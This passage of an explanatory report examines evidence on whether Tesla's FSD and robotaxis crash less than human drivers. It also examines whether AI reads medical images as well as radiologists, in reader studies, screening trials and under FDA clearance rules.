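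Real drivers may not be so selective about when they use FSD, especially within one type of road, so some of the reduction could well be real. But Reuters cites research showing that people often switch such systems off when traffic gets complicated. People who pay for FSD may also be more careful than other Tesla owners. Koopman concludes that a fair comparison might or might not show that FSD is more dangerous than manual driving.

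The figures are still less informative about the software alone. Imagine software that would cause a major collision every 50,000 miles if nobody were watching, and drivers who prevent 99 out of every 100. Together they would have one every 5 million miles, which is close to Tesla's result. Without the driver, this software would crash 13 times as often as Tesla's average American. Software that almost never needed help could produce the same figure, and Tesla's collision counts can't distinguish the two. Former Tesla workers who labelled video for training told Reuters that they had seen drivers take over at the last second when FSD missed pedestrians in crosswalks. (Reuters did not see the videos.)

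Musk told shareholders in November 2025 that Tesla would look at its safety statistics and allow drivers to text within a month or two. Six months later, Tesla had still not allowed this. The statistics come from drivers who were supposed to be watching the road, so they can't show what would happen if drivers stopped watching.

### Do the robotaxis crash four times as often as people?

Two Fortune articles from February 2026 report that Tesla's robotaxis crash about four times as often as human drivers. According to *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026), the claim came from the website Electrek, which divided an estimated 800,000 miles by 14 reported crashes in Austin and got one crash per 57,000 miles. *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* (Gioino, 2026) compares this with Tesla's figure of one minor collision per 229,000 miles for American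 drivers, who at that rate would have had 3.5 collisions over the same distance.

Fourteen is a small count, but not small enough to dismiss. Its 95% confidence interval is 7.7 to 23.5, so the robotaxi rate would be 2.2 to 6.7 times the human rate if everything else in the comparison were right. But the comparison has several other problems.

The mileage is an estimate that counts only paid miles, but robotaxis also drive, and can crash, without passengers. If half the miles were unpaid, the total was 1.6 million and the factor is 2, with an interval of 1.1 to 3.4.

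The two sides of the comparison also count different events. Tesla's minor collisions are jolts strong enough to nearly set off the airbags, while the robotaxi reports include much gentler contacts. In the five newest of the 14 robotaxi crashes, one car hit a fixed object at 17 mph, one hit a truck at 4 mph, two backed into objects at 1 and 2 mph, and one was standing still when it and a bus collided. If only the 17 mph crash would meet Tesla's definition, and the other nine crashes were a similar mix, the comparison would be about three collisions against 3.5.

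Using a different human crash rate for comparison can even reverse the result. Human ridehail drivers in San Francisco had 64.9 crashes per million miles when researchers counted light contacts recorded by in-car sensors. The robotaxis had 17.5, about a quarter as many. This comparison isn't fair either, because the cities and reporting rules differ.

One error makes the robotaxis look better than they should. Tesla derived the 229,000-mile figure without counting minor collisions. It took its tow-away estimate for American drivers and assumed that they have as many minor collisions for each major one as people driving Teslas manually. If the tow-away estimate makes human drivers look three times as dangerous as they are, so does the 229,000-mile figure. The robotaxis also had safety monitors on board until at least 22 January 2026, so the 14 crashes happened under human supervision.

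### Newer crash reports

Tesla originally blacked out the descriptions of these robotaxi crashes, but many are now public. Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month*, reports that 17 incidents between July 2025 and March 2026 happened at an average of 5.9 mph. Other drivers caused many of them, for example by running into a stopped Tesla. In both crashes in the June 2026 filing, another vehicle hit a stationary robotaxi. This supports the view that many of the reported crashes are minor. But it would be unfair to drop the crashes that robotaxis didn't cause and compare the rest with all human crashes, since human drivers also get hit by other drivers.

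The newest count, from Motorhead, lists 43 robotaxi crashes since July 2025. Of these, 24 happened during nearly 2 million miles of driverless operation up to September 2026. That is about 12 crashes per million miles, or 2.7 times the human figure that Gioino used (interval 1.8 to 4.1). Crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September, but without monthly mileage it's hard to tell how much of this comes from a larger fleet. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes eight crashes in the first two months of Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, which are hard to interpret for the same reason.

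Even now, the reports can give a misleading picture of what happened. In Dallas, a robotaxi drove over a pothole at 29 mph, and a passenger later claimed to have sought medical care. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* lists this as a collision with a fixed object. In five other crashes, according to Motorhead, a remote worker was driving the car, though Tesla reported its automated system as engaged. Those five crashes were human errors, but in at least four, the software had stopped or couldn't continue by itself.

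Comparing injuries would be fairer than comparing contacts. Motorhead mentions only one injury crash among the 24. At the rate in Waymo's benchmark for Austin, human drivers would have six or seven injury crashes in 2 million miles, or about 4.4 without the correction for unreported crashes. Even if 4.4 were expected, chance would produce one or none about 7% of the time. The robotaxis also drive in other cities, so this is only weak evidence that they may be less dangerous than the headlines suggest.

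### What the regulator has said

Tesla didn't answer Reuters' detailed questions. On its website, the company concedes that the US average has limitations but says the comparison between its own cars makes the benefit of FSD "clear and undeniable".

NHTSA didn't address the findings either, and referred Reuters to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising. The commission declined to comment and had taken no enforcement action against Tesla. The senators then asked NHTSA whether it had ever evaluated Tesla's claims or requested the data behind them, and asked for a reply by 6 July 2026. According to their letter, the agency had recently described its crash reporting order as an early warning of defects, not a way to compare safety records. It is unclear whether NHTSA has replied.

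NHTSA investigates particular faults. In May it had four open investigations into FSD and Autopilot, including one into cars that ran red lights or turned into oncoming traffic. In October it also began evaluating a complaint that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones, according to its *ODI Resume* (2026). These inquiries could lead to a recall without establishing whether FSD raises or lowers the number of crashes.

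Outsiders can't establish from the federal records whether Tesla's driving software is safer than a human driver. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla files about 85% of all crash reports for driver-assistance systems and blacks out the description in 99.9% of its own. Electrek has been matching the reports to local news stories. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counts 236 crashes for July 2026, four of them fatal, and *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) added three fatal crashes in November. Lambert accepts that Tesla's high total is not necessarily a problem, because its customers probably drive more miles with such systems than other companies' customers do.

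### What can be said about Tesla

Drivers have roughly 40 to 70% fewer major collisions per mile with FSD on than with it off, in similar Teslas on the same type of road. Nobody outside Tesla can say how much of that is due to FSD. Tesla could find out by offering free FSD to a random half of the owners who don't have it, then comparing the two groups' collision rates over all their miles, whether FSD is on or off. That would remove the effect of drivers choosing to use FSD on easier trips, and it would cost Tesla little because the company already collects the data.

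The claim that FSD is seven to ten times safer than a human driver is unsupported. The evidence also doesn't show that Tesla's robotaxis are safer than human drivers, or that they are four times worse. Complete mileage and a count of injury crashes would be a much better starting point for judging safety than either figure.

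## Does AI read medical images better than radiologists in tests on stored cases?

Software often scores higher than radiologists when both read the same stored scans in a test. Its lead tends to shrink or disappear when researchers compare its readings with the decisions radiologists made at work. Results also vary so much between products that a good result for one is weak evidence about another.

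### How a reader study works

A reader study that compares software with radiologists usually has five steps:

1. The researchers collect stored scans, usually an enriched set of a few hundred.
2. They decide on a reference standard, such as a biopsy for cancers and two years without a diagnosis for healthy patients.
3. Every radiologist reads every scan and rates how suspicious it looks. The software gives each scan a score too.
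4. The researchers calculate an AUC for each radiologist and compare the average with the software's AUC.
5. They choose a threshold, or cut-off score, and compare sensitivity and specificity.

The AI and the radiologists read the same scans, so neither can score better by getting an easier set. But the researchers' choices in the other steps can still favour one side.

Measured accuracy depends partly on the choice of reference standard. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* tested two commercial products on X-rays of patients who had also had a CT scan, which is much more detailed. The CT scans confirmed 3,573 abnormalities, but radiologists could see only 1,981 of them (55%) on the X-rays, and the study calculated sensitivity from those alone. A product that caught 80% of the visible abnormalities and none of the others would have caught 44% of the total.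 The 80% is a fairer measure of how well the product reads X-rays, though the 44% is closer to what a patient would want to know.

Many studies have no biopsy or CT scan to check against. In 13 of the 34 studies of AI-assisted cancer diagnosis that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, the opinion of a senior radiologist or a panel counted as the right answer, so the software could not outscore those experts.

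Researchers also set thresholds in different ways. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) pooled the sensitivity and specificity of software in nine studies. Four used the developer's threshold or one built into the model, and three matched the software's specificity to that of a human reader. The other two used whichever threshold worked best on the test cases. This makes the software look more accurate than it would be in practice, because a hospital has to set its threshold before it knows who has cancer.

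### The early studies

*Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Nagendran, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 81 non-randomised studies, published between 2010 and June 2019, that tested deep-learning software against clinicians. Deep-learning software learns from labelled images which features matter, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Radiology accounted for 36 of the studies, and most of the others were about eyes, skin, the digestive system or tissue samples.

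Only nine of the 81 studies were prospective, and only six of those tested the software in a working clinic. The median study compared the software with four experts. The median test set had 337 cases, and disease was present in about 44% of cases. In 33 studies, the clinicians saw only the image.

The reviewers rated 58 of the 81 studies at high risk of bias, most often because of problems in the analysis, such as having too few participants or leaving out enrolled patients. Even so, 61 of the 81 abstracts described the software as at least comparable to clinicians. Of these, 23 called it superior, and none of those mentioned that prospective trials were still needed. The reviewers concluded that "many arguably exaggerated claims exist", according to Medical Xpress' *Concerns over 'exaggerated' study claims of AI outperforming doctors* (2020).

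A result with a high risk of bias may still be right, but one example in the review shows how far accuracy can fall in a randomised trial. Software for diagnosing cataracts in children was 98% accurate in a non-randomised test. In a randomised trial with 350 patients at Chinese eye clinics, it was 87% accurate, compared with 99% for senior consultants.

### What had changed by 2026

Later studies are much larger, and more of them test software on data that its developers didn't use. Ciurescu and colleagues found 26 eligible studies of AI in breast screening, published between 2019 and 2025. Of these, 24 used test data that were independent of the software's development. Fourteen reported an AUC for software working alone, covering 1.2 million examinations in total.

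The pooled AUC was 0.89, but it is a poor guide to how software would do in any particular clinic. The 95% prediction interval, the range where a new study's result would be expected to fall, runs from 0.73 to 0.96. Ciurescu and colleagues also found no measurable improvement in AUC over the period, but their estimate of the trend is very uncertain and is consistent with a substantial improvement.

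The shortage of prospective evidence has hardly changed. Only four of the 26 breast-screening studies were prospective or randomised. *Eleven Takeaways from New Analysis of CT-Based AI for Lung Cancer Screening* (Hall, 2026) describes a review of 16 products with the CE mark, which a device needs for sale in the European Union. Only four (6.7%) of the published studies supporting these products were prospective, and none measured the effect on patients' outcomes. Zhao and colleagues had concerns about bias in half of the 34 studies they reviewed. That is a smaller share than the 72% at high risk in the 2020 review, but the two reviews used different criteria, so the drop may not be real.

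### Why radiologists look better in some mammogram studies

*Standalone AI for Breast Cancer Detection at Screening Digital Mammography* (Yoon, Strand and Baltzer, 2023) pooled 16 studies that compared software working alone with radiologists. Some were reader studies, and others used historic cohorts, in which the software reads stored mammograms from a screening programme and researchers compare its answers with the radiologists' original decisions. Four studies covered tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a layered picture of the breast.

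| Type of study | Sensitivity, radiologists | Sensitivity, AI | Specificity, radiologists | Specificity, AI | AUC, radiologists | AUC, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader studies (6) | 72.4% | 80.8% | 81.6% | 76.9% | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Historic cohorts (7) | 72.6% | 75.8% | 96.4% | 95.6% | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Tomosynthesis (4) | 77.9% | 88.8% | 81.6% | 63.1% | 0.79 | 0.90 |

In the reader studies, the software's AUC was higher than the radiologists' by a statistically significant margin. In the historic cohorts it was lower, but that difference could be due to chance. The software's AUC was nearly the same in both, so the reversal comes almost entirely from the radiologists, whose AUC was 0.81 in the reader studies and 0.96 at work in the historic cohorts.

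Radiologists' specificity was 15 points lower in the reader studies. Yoon and colleagues point to the laboratory effect, in which people behave differently because they are being tested, and this may well be part of the explanation. But the software's specificity was lower too, by 19 points, and software isn't subject to that effect, so harder cases or different thresholds must account for some of the change. Several reader studies included women with benign lumps that had needed a biopsy, which are easy to mistake for cancer.

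The two AUCs for radiologists also come from different kinds of data. In a reader study, radiologists can rate their suspicion on a scale. At work they only decide whether to recall the woman, so Yoon and colleagues had to fit a curve through the results of separate studies. Sensitivity and specificity don't depend on that curve, and on those measures the software and the radiologists were nearly tied in the historic cohorts. The software caught about three more cancers in every hundred and raised about eight more false alarms per thousand healthy women. The gap between 0.96 and 0.89 therefore probably exaggerates any advantage the radiologists had.

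Historic cohorts have their own bias, which favours radiologists. Doctors find most cancers in a screening programme because radiologists recall women for more tests. If the software flags a cancer that the radiologists missed, nobody does a biopsy, and the study counts the flag as a false alarm unless the cancer is diagnosed during follow-up.

A Danish study of 249,402 screenings, *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, groups the cancers by how they were detected. Two radiologists had read each mammogram, with arbitration if they disagreed. The researchers set the software's threshold so that its sensitivity matched the first reader's average.

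| Cancers flagged | Found at screening (about 1,476) | Interval cancers (about 557) | Total (2,033) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First radiologist | 1,252 | 39 | 1,291 |
| Software | 1,166 | 126 | 1,292 |

The totals match because of how the researchers set the threshold, but the software flagged fewer of the cancers found at screening and three times as many interval cancers. The first radiologist could flag an interval cancer and then be overruled. In practice, the software might not have led to the diagnosis of all 126 interval cancers it flagged, because follow-up tests could have missed some. Its recall rate was also slightly higher, 3.0% compared with 2.8%.

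By this count the software was about as good as one radiologist, but the screening service uses two. Together they found the 1,476 cancers in the first column, 184 more than the software flagged in total. An earlier review by Freeman and colleagues, which Yoon and colleagues summarise, found that 34 of 36 AI systems were less accurate than a single radiologist, and all 36 were less accurate than two radiologists deciding together. The bias towards radiologists also affects these comparisons.

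The reversal doesn't appear in every study. Of the 14 studies with an AUC in the review by Ciurescu and colleagues, only three also reported one for radiologists on the same mammograms. The software had a higher AUC than the radiologists in an enriched test with 101 radiologists (0.84 versus 0.81), and a lower one in a cohort that compared it with the radiologists who had interpreted the same screens (0.83 versus 0.93). But in a Korean screening cohort, the software's AUC was higher (0.80 versus 0.74).

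### One product against 552 readers

Everyone who reads mammograms for England's breast screening programme must take a regular test called PERFORMS, made up of 60 difficult examinations. Yan Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham ran a commercial product, Lunit Insight MMG, on two of these tests and compared its results with those of 552 people. Of these, 315 were radiologists and most of the others were radiographers.

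*AI Performs Comparably to Human Readers of Mammograms* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 77% for the software, against 90% and 76% for the human readers. These figures are for thresholds the researchers chose to match the human average. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, also reports quite different results at the threshold the developer recommends.

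| Reader and threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Average human reader | 90% | 76% |
| Software, matched to human sensitivity (score of 3.06) | 90% | 77% |
| Software, matched to human specificity (score of 2.91) | 91% | 76% |
| Software, developer's threshold (score of 10.38) | 84% | 89% |

The test covered 240 breasts, 70 of them with cancer. At the developer's threshold, the software missed about 11 cancers, compared with seven for the average reader, but raised about 22 fewer false alarms. Chance could explain the difference in missed cancers but not the difference in false alarms. Which is better depends on how many more false alarms are worth accepting to find one more cancer.

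The software's AUC was 0.93, compared with 0.88 for the human readers, and that difference wasn't statistically significant either. The study had 552 human readers, so it measured their average very precisely, but it measured the software's sensitivity on only 70 cancers. The researchers acknowledged that the test was too small to show equivalence at the developer's threshold. "Comparably" in the press release therefore means that the researchers found no clear difference in overall performance, which is weaker than showing that there is none.

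### Chest X-rays

Louis Plesner and colleagues in Denmark compared four commercial AI products with the reports 72 radiologists had written in their ordinary work, using 2,040 consecutive chest X-rays from four hospitals. The study covered three findings: a collapsed lung, fluid around the lungs, and airspace disease, a pattern that pneumonia can cause. A third of the X-rays showed at least one of these.

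RSNA's *Radiologists Outperformed AI in Identifying Lung Diseases on Chest X-ray* (2023) reports that four AI products missed about as many findings as radiologists did but raised more false alarms. When radiologists reported a collapsed lung, they were right 96% of the time, compared with 56 to 86% for the products. For airspace disease, at least half of the products' alarms were false. In one patient, all four products mistook a fold of skin for a collapsed lung.

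The products did worse when a patient had several conditions at once, as many elderly hospital patients do. Plesner points out that many studies claiming superiority for AI tested it on simpler cases and gave the radiologists only the image, without the patient's history or earlier scans. The Danish results, however, depend on the manufacturers' thresholds. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but caused the products to miss more disease.

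Studies of lung nodules, small spots that may be cancer, also have conflicting results. Diagnostic Imaging's *Four out of Seven AI Algorithms Offer Better Lung Nodule Detection* describes a test on chest X-rays of 386 patients, 144 of whom had nodules. Four of seven products did better than the average of 17 radiologists. But in *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists*, which used 102 routine chest CT scans, two radiologists found 90 to 94% of the nodules and two products found 80 to 89%. The products also raised more false alarms, 5.3 to 8.0 per scan compared with 1.6 to 3.6 for the radiologists. Because it tested only two radiologists, this study is weak evidence about radiologists in general.

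The most useful comparison for a hospital choosing a product appeared in May 2026. Ahmed Maiter and colleagues in Sheffield ran seven commercial products on chest X-rays of 5,235 patients whom family doctors had referred for any reason. Hospital records later confirmed lung cancer in 1.6% of the patients, and the tumour was visible on the X-ray in 72 patients (1.4% of the total). According to *Commercial AI Varies in Lung Cancer Detection*, a report on the study, the radiologists' original reports identified 43 of the 72 visible cancers, a sensitivity of 59.7%, and had a specificity of 98.6%.

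The most sensitive product found 56 of the cancers and the least sensitive found 15. Three products found more than the radiologists and four found fewer. Each product raised between 10 and 2,039 more false alarms than the radiologists did. If each false alarm had led to a CT scan, the extra cost for this group of patients would have been between £1,200 and £244,000.

Products that raised more false alarms didn't always find more cancers. The lowest specificity among the products was 58.9% and the lowest overall accuracy was 58.7%. These figures almost certainly belong to the same product, which would mean it found roughly 32 of the 72 cancers. It therefore did worse than the radiologists at both finding cancers and avoiding false alarms.

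Overall accuracy is a misleading measure when disease is this rare. The radiologists were 98.1% accurate, but a program that labelled every patient disease-free would have been 98.6% accurate.

The products often disagreed about the same X-ray. AuntMinnie's *AI devices vary widely in lung cancer detection* gives their agreement as 0.24, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The study covers only one hospital trust and one X-ray system, so the ranking of products might differ elsewhere. But all seven products read the same images, so the choice of patients can't explain the differences between their results.

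### General-purpose models

The products above were built for particular imaging tasks. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can also interpret images, and the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India tests them on cases that radiologists find difficult. In September 2025, radiologists correctly diagnosed 83% of the 50 cases in the first version of its test, Radiology's Last Exam, compared with 45% for trainees and 30% for the best model, GPT-5. Gemini 3.0 Pro soon overtook the trainees on the same cases, according to CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*.

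The second version has 200 cases and takes into account the confidence rating that a model must give each diagnosis. A model may also answer that it doesn't know. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 points and the best of 16 models scored 758, or 77% as many, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. Many models gave wrong answers with full confidence, so a doctor who relied on their confidence ratings would have no warning of those errors.

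These scores go out of date quickly, as the first version showed. They also come from unusually hard cases, on which the radiologists earned only half the points, so they don't show how well AI or the radiologists would read routine scans.

A model that writes fluent reports can still fail at a simpler task, such as finding lung nodules. AuntMinnie's *VLMs miss most lung nodules on chest x-rays* describes a test of six vision-language models, which take images and answer in text. The best, LLaVA-Rad, was made for chest X-rays and found 27% of the nodules. Another found one nodule in 154 cases. These are research models, and the result doesn't apply to the newest general-purpose ones.

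### What US clearance requires

Imaging software can get FDA clearance without being shown to outperform radiologists, although companies often mention clearance in their advertising and a buyer could easily take it as proof of better performance. Most such products reach the American market through the 510(k) process, in which the company must show that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The new product must have the same intended use as the predicate and be as safe and effective. Its technology may differ if the differences don't raise new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness.

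If no suitable predicate exists, a company with a low- or moderate-risk product can use a route called De Novo. It must show that the product's benefits outweigh its risks when the company follows certain rules. Once the FDA grants the request, the product can serve as a predicate for later ones. Neither route requires a product to outperform a radiologist.

The evidence the FDA expects depends on the software's intended use. If the software moves urgent scans to the front of the queue, the company can usually test it alone on stored scans. If it marks suspicious areas or helps with a diagnosis, the FDA often expects a study in which radiologists read the same cases with and without it. A good result in such a study reflects the combined performance of the radiologists and the software.

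In the studies that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, which used this design, average sensitivity rose from 67% without AI to 79% with it, and specificity rose from 82% to 87%. Most of the studies separated the two readings by one week to six months so that the radiologists would forget the cases. In four studies, however, the radiologists saw the software's output straight after their first reading and could then revise their answer, so some of the improvement in those studies may have come from looking at the scan twice.

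Comparing each product with an earlier one, its predicate, also allows small losses to build up. A product that is worse than its predicate by too little for a study to detect can become the predicate for another that is slightly worse again. A buyer can't tell from the clearance alone whether this has happened.

The Sheffield comparison shows how much products can differ even when regulators allow their sale. *Comparative Radiology Study Reveals 'Significant Variability' with AI CXR Software* (Hall, 2026) reports that all seven had the CE mark, but only one, Qure.ai's qXR, also had FDA clearance. Four products that could legally be sold in Europe for reading chest X-rays found fewer lung cancers than the radiologists had already reported. European and American rules differ, so the results don't measure how strict the FDA is.

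## What happened when AI was tried in working radiology departments?

In breast screening, radiologists working with AI have found at least as many cancers as those working without it, and usually more. This is good evidence for giving radiologists the software, but it doesn't show that the software reads scans better than they do. There is less evidence on AI working alone, and the results are more mixed.

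### A randomised trial in Sweden

The strongest evidence comes from the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to breast screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. In the group without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to check. Only one radiologist read about 90% of the AI group's mammograms, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

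The first four rows of the table come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). The other rows come from Gommers and colleagues and from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
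| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, an increase of 29% (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with only seven more false alarms (772 compared with 765). Radiologists also did 44% fewer readings, but their workload may not have fallen by as much, because a reading could take longer when the software has marked several areas.

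In the MASAI trial, a radiologist still read every mammogram, but for most women AI replaced the second radiologist. The trial is therefore good evidence that one radiologist with AI can do the work of two without it.

The results apply to version 1.7 of the software. *Performance across different versions* compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 of what appears to be the same product on stored mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers. An update could therefore change which women get a second reader.

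### Why the trial waited for interval cancers

Interval cancers, which appear between screenings after a clear result, are a better test of AI than the number of cancers found at screening. They tend to be more aggressive, and there should be fewer of them if AI helps radiologists catch dangerous cancers earlier. The number found at screening doesn't measure how many cancers the radiologists missed, and it can rise because they are finding tumours that would never have harmed anyone.

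Counting interval cancers took years because the researchers had to follow each woman in the MASAI trial until her next screening or for two years. The last women joined in December 2022, and the final results appeared in January 2026.

The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, and the group without AI had 1.76. This met the trial's 20% non-inferiority margin, but chance could easily explain the difference. ecancer nevertheless reported that AI reduces later cancer diagnoses by 12%. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 versus 89) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 versus 59), but these numbers are too small to be conclusive.

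A large reduction in interval cancers may not be possible. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the original mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. For 82 of the women, the radiologists could see no sign of cancer even in hindsight.

The sensitivity figures combine cancers found at screening with those found later. Screening found 338 of 420 known cancers (80.5%) with AI and 262 of 355 (73.8%) without it. The difference was statistically significant, but it came mostly from the extra cancers found at screening.

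### A German study in which radiologists chose when to use AI

The PRAIM study covered 463,094 women at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023 (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each could use their ordinary software or an AI viewer made by the German company Vara. The AI viewer tagged more than half of the mammograms as normal. If a radiologist cleared a mammogram that the AI had flagged as highly suspicious, an alert prompted them to look again.

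The researchers counted a mammogram in the AI group if at least one of its two radiologists had used the AI viewer. The list of waiting mammograms showed which ones were tagged "normal". Some radiologists read those in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because it had better tools for examining suspicious cases. As a result, the group without AI had more of the mammograms that were likely to show cancer.

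A made-up example shows how much this can distort the results. Suppose 10,000 mammograms tagged normal contain 10 cancers, another 10,000 contain 110, and radiologists find them all with or without AI. They use the AI viewer for 80% of the first batch and 40% of the second. The mammograms read with the viewer then include 52 cancers in 12,000, or 4.3 per 1,000, and those read without it include 68 in 8,000, or 8.5 per 1,000. AI appears to halve the detection rate, although it had no effect on how many cancers radiologists found.

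The researchers learned about the problem during the study and changed their analysis. For each mammogram, they estimated the probability that radiologists would use AI, given who was reading it and whether it had a "normal" tag. They then gave the most weight to mammograms that were about equally likely to be read with or without AI. In the example, this method gives both groups the same mix of mammograms and the same rate, 7.0 cancers per 1,000.

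In the real study, the adjustment changed the results a lot.

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 | +18% |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% |

The adjusted increase in cancers has a 95% confidence interval of 6% to 31%, which doesn't account for errors in the adjustment. To check for such errors, the researchers ran the same analysis on a placebo intervention that should have had no effect, and found a difference of only 0.8%. The confidence interval for that difference was −10% to +12%, so a moderate bias could still have gone unnoticed.

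Another of the study's results depends less on the adjustment. Radiologists diagnosed 204 cancers after an alert prompted them to reconsider a mammogram they had cleared. That is 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, close to the adjusted increase of 1.0. The second radiologist might have caught some of these cancers anyway, but the alerts probably helped. PRAIM has not yet reported interval cancers.

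### A South Korean study with one reader

AI-STREAM tested AI in South Korea's national screening programme, with a single radiologist's reading as the comparison. It followed 24,543 women and compared breast radiologists' results with and without AI, according to CancerNetwork's *AI-Assisted Mammography Screenings Show Preliminary Detection Improvement*. IntuitionLabs' *AI Radiology Accuracy* (2026) reports that radiologists found 140 cancers with AI, an increase of 13.8%, which implies about 123 without it. The recall rate didn't change significantly. The study was not randomised, and the gain of about 17 cancers is small in absolute terms.

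In Denmark, the cancer detection rate rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screenings after AI was introduced, and false alarms fell from 2.4% to 1.6%, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance*. Other changes over the same period could have contributed.

Together, these studies are strong evidence that radiologists with AI do at least as well as radiologists without it. They can't show that AI would do better alone, because radiologists still made the decisions.

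### When AI replaces a reader

ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study published in 2023, came closer to testing AI alone. The AI and two radiologists read each mammogram independently, so the researchers could compare different combinations of readers. One radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls, according to Eisemann and colleagues. AuntMinnie reports that AI alone was on par with two radiologists.

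However, "AI alone" still involved radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that a consensus conference discussed the mammograms the AI flagged. The AI replaced the initial readings, but people still decided which women to recall.

A Spanish trial led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot went further by letting AI clear mammograms without a radiologist. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports the results for 31,301 women. The researchers assessed every woman's mammogram in two ways. In one, two radiologists read it without AI. In the other, the AI cleared it if the risk was low, and otherwise two radiologists read it with AI support.

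The AI strategy reduced radiologists' workload by 64% and raised the number of cancers found from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, but it increased recalls by 15%. In absolute numbers, it found about 30 more cancers and recalled about 220 more women. It failed the trial's non-inferiority test for recalls. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, but wrongly says that this passed the test.

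The extra cancers must have been found in the AI-supported readings, since a mammogram that is cleared automatically and read by nobody can't lead to a diagnosis. The trial shows that the whole strategy found more cancers, but not that the AI was better than radiologists at recognising healthy women. Ordinary double reading also protected the women throughout.

Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened in PRAIM if nobody had read the mammograms that the AI tagged normal. The workload would have fallen by 57%, and the adjusted number of cancers found would still have been 17% higher than without AI. Radiologists in the AI group would have missed the 20 cancers they found among the mammograms tagged normal. The calculation assumes that they would have read the remaining mammograms the same way. But *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*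 notes that people flag more images when abnormal ones become more common, and calls for prospective tests.

A much larger British trial, EDITH, will test AI as a replacement for the second reader of mammograms. It is due to include 700,000 women at 30 sites (Yesil, 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*). In *Real potential but not a quick fix*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the start of recruitment but warns that the software won't solve the immediate shortage of radiologists.

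AI can also do work that no reader was doing before. In ScreenTrustMRI, published in December 2026, AI identified women who had clear mammograms but a high risk of cancer. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that those who then had an MRI scan had a more than fivefold lower rate of "early detection failure". This use of AI is promising, but the result doesn't compare AI with radiologists, and the cancers were detected by the MRI scans.

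### Brain haemorrhages in Moscow

AI alone did clearly worse than radiologists in a large study of emergency brain scans. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues, 2025) compared three commercial products with radiologists at 67 Moscow medical organisations. The products had processed 439,542 CT scans, and two experts checked a random sample of 3,409.

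| | AI alone | Radiologists with access to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Haemorrhages missed, out of 1,101 | 45 | 12 |
| False alarms, out of 2,308 patients without one | 293 | 4 |
| Sensitivity | 95.9% | 98.9% |
| Specificity | 87.3% | 99.8% |

The AI raised a false alarm for about one in eight patients without a haemorrhage. One product raised 153 of the 293 false alarms, but the better two had specificities of only 91% and 92%.

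The design favoured the radiologists in some ways. They could see the AI's answer, so the study can't show how well they would have done without it. The experts who set the reference standard could see both sets of answers, and may have been inclined to agree with their colleagues. However, they would have had to be wrong about nearly all of the 293 false alarms to erase the difference in specificity, which is very unlikely. But the researchers also excluded scans that the AI had failed to process properly, which favoured the AI.

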